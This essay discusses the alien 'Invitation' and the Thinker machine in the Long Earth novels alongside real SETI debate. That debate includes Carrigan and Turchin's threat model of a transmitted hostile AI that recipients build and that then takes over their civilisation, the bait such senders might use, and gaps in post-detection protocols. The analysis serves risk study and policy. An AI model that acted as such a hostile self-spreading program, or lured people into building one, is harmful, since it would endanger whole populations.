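Among the Next, the faction that opposes the Thinker is called the Humble. They take their name from Stan Berg, one of the Next, who urged his followers to "be humble in the face of the universe" and died saving the Long Earth from the silver beetles. The Humble think ordinary humans should be humble in the face of the Next. They claim to oppose the project for everyone's good. According to TV Tropes, Indra, who is among the most intelligent of the Next and the most respectful towards humans, tells them they are really afraid of being supplanted by whoever sent the Invitation.

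Indra may be right that the Next have selfish motives, but their advice about the machine could still be good. They also know better than most what happens when a cleverer group arrives, since they are cleverer than ordinary humans and seem likely to replace them eventually. Their worry about the senders is as reasonable as humans' worry about the Next.

### The argument against building

The Humble could have borrowed a better argument from the real literature on SETI. Richard Carrigan, a physicist at Fermilab, and Turchin, who studies risks of human extinction, have both defended versions of it. It runs roughly as follows:

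1. A message can carry a working design for a machine, including an artificial intelligence.
2. The people who receive it can't be sure what the machine will do until they run it.
3. They don't know what the senders want, and senders who gain from being obeyed have the most reason to broadcast.
4. If many people receive the message, somebody will build the machine.

Carrigan put the useful information in the human genome at only 0.05 gigabytes, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006). Turchin considers a transmitter that sends 100 bits a second and repeats its message within about a year. At that rate, the genome data would take 46 days to send, and about 0.4 gigabytes could be sent in a year. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take some 2,500 years. The senders would need a faster transmitter or a much smaller program that could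 improve itself once it was running. Turchin expects the small program, and the Invitation's plans for "kick-starting" an intelligence sound similar.

He also suggests how aliens might explain such a program. They could send pictures line by line, as early television did, and show radio components next to their symbols. Anyone who can receive the message must already have such components. The aliens would then use the symbols to draw the circuit diagram of a very simple computer, which the receivers could simulate on one of their own.

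Most of Carrigan's critics addressed his suggestion that a signal might infect computers directly. A paper by Leech, which The SETI League publicised, concluded that such fears were unfounded. Computer viruses exploit faults in particular systems, and the aliens have never seen ours. According to iTnews' *ET could hack internet*, Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute added that radio searches average the signal, which destroys any complex content. That is true of the initial search, but astronomers who had found a real signal would want to record the details, as Welch and Dev do. Neither reply deals with a design that people study and then choose to build. In the novel, a message can carry such a design, and the Invitation even decodes itself.

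Checking the design is harder. Carrigan warned that a message could easily be so large that its intent "would not be apparent". Hippke and Learned (2018) concluded in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty. Our use of large programs that nobody can prove to be free of faults is a weak precedent for accepting that risk, because customers can question or sue the programs' human makers. A better argument for building is that a big project takes time, so engineers could learn from each part as they built it and stop if they disliked what they found. A reader who commented on the Centauri Dreams article thought that benevolent aliens would foresee the problem and keep their messages fairly simple, which would make plans for a computer the size of a continent a bad sign.

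The Next are poorly placed to check the plans, because they are building the Thinker partly to read the rest of the message. They have two advantages over us. The first is that the Long Earth already has a powerful AI, Lobsang, though he is in retirement by 2070. Turchin thinks the best protection is to wait until humanity has a powerful AI of its own, which could recognise a hostile one. The second advantage is isolation, since a hostile machine on a distant Earth couldn't send a signal to anyone else's network. Isolation would protect very well against a machine that humans had designed, but it is much less reassuring here, because the Invitation reached many worlds at once and the Thinker's purpose has to do with travelling between them.

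Turchin estimates that humanity spends about one hundred-millionth of its resources on deliberate messages to the stars. He argues that a civilisation captured by a self-copying message would spend most of its resources on sending the message further, and so would send about ten million times as many signals as a healthy one. If the Galaxy contained ten million healthy civilisations and one captured one, a signal would be as likely to come from the captured civilisation as from all the healthy ones combined.

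This estimate depends on richer civilisations spending as small a share of their resources on broadcasts as we do. If they spent a thousand times as large a share, the chance that the signal came from the captured civilisation would drop from one half to about one in a thousand. There may also be no captured civilisations. Turchin concedes that the strategy is useless to anyone who can travel at close to the speed of light, since they would arrive soon after their message. The argument still supports a weaker claim, that we can infer little about the friendliness of the average broadcaster from that of the average civilisation. That seems right to the extent that broadcasting takes a lot of resources and benefits the sender.

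He lists several kinds of bait a hostile sender might use. One is an offer to join a "Galactic Alliance" against some threat, which requires building an installation from the enclosed plans. "JOIN US" is much the same offer without the threat. He accepts that such an offer could be sincere, and that a desperate civilisation might be right to take the risk. If it has a 1% chance of surviving on its own, and the alien machine is equally likely to save or destroy it, running the machine would make survival fifty times more likely.

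By the same reasoning, the people of the Long Earth should be careful. Yellowstone ruined the Datum and the beetles destroyed another Earth, but humanity survived both because it lives on so many worlds. If humanity has a 95% chance of surviving without help, and survival is all that matters, it should build the machine only if it is more than 95% sure that the senders are benevolent. In the novel, the senders want more life and joy in the universe, but the builders learn this only from the finished machine.

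The claim that somebody will build the machine depends on how many people could. If 10,000 groups had the plans, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of building it, the chance that none would is about 1 in 22,000. Turchin thinks curiosity alone would lead somebody to run the program, because anybody could do so on an ordinary computer.

The novel's best reply to the whole argument is that the Thinker can't run on an ordinary computer. The Next depend on human factories to build it, so the project would stop if enough suppliers refused. A careful majority has this power on the Long Earth but can do very little in Turchin's scenario, so the Thinker's builders can't excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have built it. However, a firm that agrees to supply parts has not necessarily thought about the risk. Most people had forgotten the Invitation by the time the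 Next needed their help, and even cooperation on this scale doesn't show that they consented.

### Listening, replying and building

Critics often divide writers on this subject into contact optimists and contact pessimists. The Herald's reviewer puts Sagan in the first group and the physicist Stephen Hawking in the second. Sagan believed that any species that survived long enough to spend large amounts of energy on signals must be peaceful, and Cooper reads *Contact* as an argument for this view. Turchin replies that a civilisation could have stopped fighting itself without caring about anyone else, just as the cells of a fox cooperate with each other but the fox still eats mice.

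The two labels hide a disagreement about which activity is dangerous. In 2010 Hawking compared a visit from aliens to Columbus's arrival in America, which went badly for Native Americans. Five years later he helped launch Breakthrough Listen, a search for alien signals, to which the investor Yuri Milner had committed $100 million. These positions are consistent because listening doesn't reveal our location.

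Pessimists like Hawking worry more about METI, the deliberate sending of messages. Senders have used the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico and a planetary radar at Evpatoria in Crimea, as Centauri Dreams (2007) mentions. The radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev defended the practice, and the novelist David Brin opposed it. Turchin thinks that listening is more dangerous than sending, because a message we send has to reach someone first, while one we receive could do harm at once and could come from much further away. His fear, though, is about what people do after they have listened, such as building a machine from the plans in a message.

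Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester who chairs the SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics, told Cooper that the concern is legitimate, but that much depends on whether the signal carries any information. A plain tone can't contain a design. Cooper compares SETI to crossing a road, which has a small risk that sensible people accept. The comparison works well for listening but less well for running an alien machine, because an accident might also harm people who didn't take the risk.

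With the Invitation, deciding whether to build is more urgent than deciding whether to reply, contrary to the usual priorities. A foolish radio reply to the galactic centre would take 26,000 years to arrive, while the Thinker is nearly complete within about a year.

Baxter has written about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if the Galaxy contains many civilisations. The Herald's reviewer recognised the theme from his *Manifold* novels. In a 2001 paper in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, he proposed the planetarium hypothesis, that aliens have surrounded us with a simulation of an empty universe. He calculated that a civilisation commanding the energy of a galaxy could perfectly simulate a world containing our present civilisation, but that no conceivable simulator could cope with a human culture spread across about 100 light years. Humanity could therefore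 test the idea by expanding until the simulation failed.

Baxter had thought seriously about advanced aliens who deceive us, though he may not have believed the hypothesis he proposed. The Long Earth books suggest a gentler reason for the silence. A species that can step has endless room and food, so it has little reason to invent technology. Only species stuck on one world are likely to build radios. This would explain why the trolls, though intelligent, have never needed one.

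### What the post-detection protocols cover

SETI researchers have had an agreed procedure for handling a detection since 1989, when the International Academy of Astronautics adopted its first declaration of principles. Discoverers were to notify other researchers, verify the signal and announce it, and nobody was to reply without international consultation. The Academy's SETI committee drafted a supplement on replies in 1995. In 2010 it adopted a shorter version of the main declaration, which still dealt mostly with radio signals. In *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) presented a further revision at a congress in Sydney.

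The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced on 5 June that it had ratified that revision. Its press release describes a process that "involved more than 350" researchers and practitioners. Garrett and colleagues invited about that many people to comment on the August 2025 draft and received 30 responses on its content. Most respondents liked the draft, and the committee later voted to approve the final text.

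Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), discoverers should seek independent confirmation, ideally from several facilities with different instruments, and then report fully to the public, other scientists and the Secretary General of the United Nations. They should not reply until the UN and other representative bodies have held consultations. The Academy has not yet worked out the procedure for these consultations. The declaration does not cover messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) before any detection.

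None of the three declarations has a rule about carrying out instructions in a message. Garrett told Cooper in January 2026 that the new protocols do not expressly address the risk of a harmful download, though he thought the guidance on safe data handling might reduce it indirectly. The 2026 text could also increase the risk, because the published report on a detection should include "any detected information content". If the signal contained plans for a machine, discoverers who followed the declaration would publish them.

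In 2018, Turchin proposed the missing rule, that nobody should follow instructions in an alien message, run a program from one or build a mechanism it describes. He also proposed keeping the message's content and exact source secret. The rule would be easy to add to the guidelines and code of conduct that the Academy plans to write. It would have limited force because the declaration is voluntary and addresses people who do SETI, whereas the builders in the novel are the Next and many manufacturers.

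The spirit of the existing rule on replies arguably covers the Thinker, because people who build it and travel to the aliens have answered the invitation. But a machine could do a great deal of damage without sending any reply, and a government that wanted to build one would surely notice that the rule doesn't cover that case.

In 2012 Baxter and John Elliott, a SETI researcher and not the co-writer of *A for Andromeda*, published *A SETI Metapolicy* in *Acta Astronautica*. *A SETI Metapolicy* calls for more comprehensive policies on detection, and for a "metapolicy" to guide the people who write them. Elliott later led the SETI Post-Detection Hub at the University of St Andrews, which brings researchers together to study these questions. Baxter's non-fiction favours planning before a signal arrives, but no such planning affects the story in *The Long Cosmos*.

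### Would states fight over the plans?

Keeping an alien message secret, as Turchin proposed, could also start a race for it, because countries that knew another had the message might assume it was about to gain a decisive advantage. In the journal *Space Policy* in 2020, Kenneth Wisian and John Traphagan argued that states might compete for a monopoly on contact with aliens, and recommended tighter security for observatories and their staff. The astronomer Jason Wright, with Chelsea Haramia and Gabriel Swiney, replied in the same journal that openness was better, because such a monopoly would be hard to achieve and the extra security could itself convince rivals that there was something to hide.

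Wright and his colleagues have the better argument when several countries can receive the signal. A distant transmission reaches the whole Earth as the planet turns, and astronomers need a second observatory to confirm it. Cooper is less confident that the results would be shared if military scientists made the discovery. A brief or faint signal that only one telescope could detect would also be easier to keep secret.

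The Invitation is close to the ideal case for openness because it arrives on so many worlds, but the old rivalries persist. Dev was reprimanded over the Chinese tablet when relations between China and the West were tense. Pratchett and Baxter remark that those tensions mean nothing two million worlds away, though his employers evidently think they still matter.

No state can monopolise the signal, but the Next are nearly the only ones who can understand it, and humans own the factories. The two sides therefore have a reason to cooperate. Publishing the message is also fairly safe, because a stranger who copied the plans could do nothing with them. If the message had described a program that could run on a laptop, publishing it would have been far more dangerous, and Turchin's case for secrecy much stronger.
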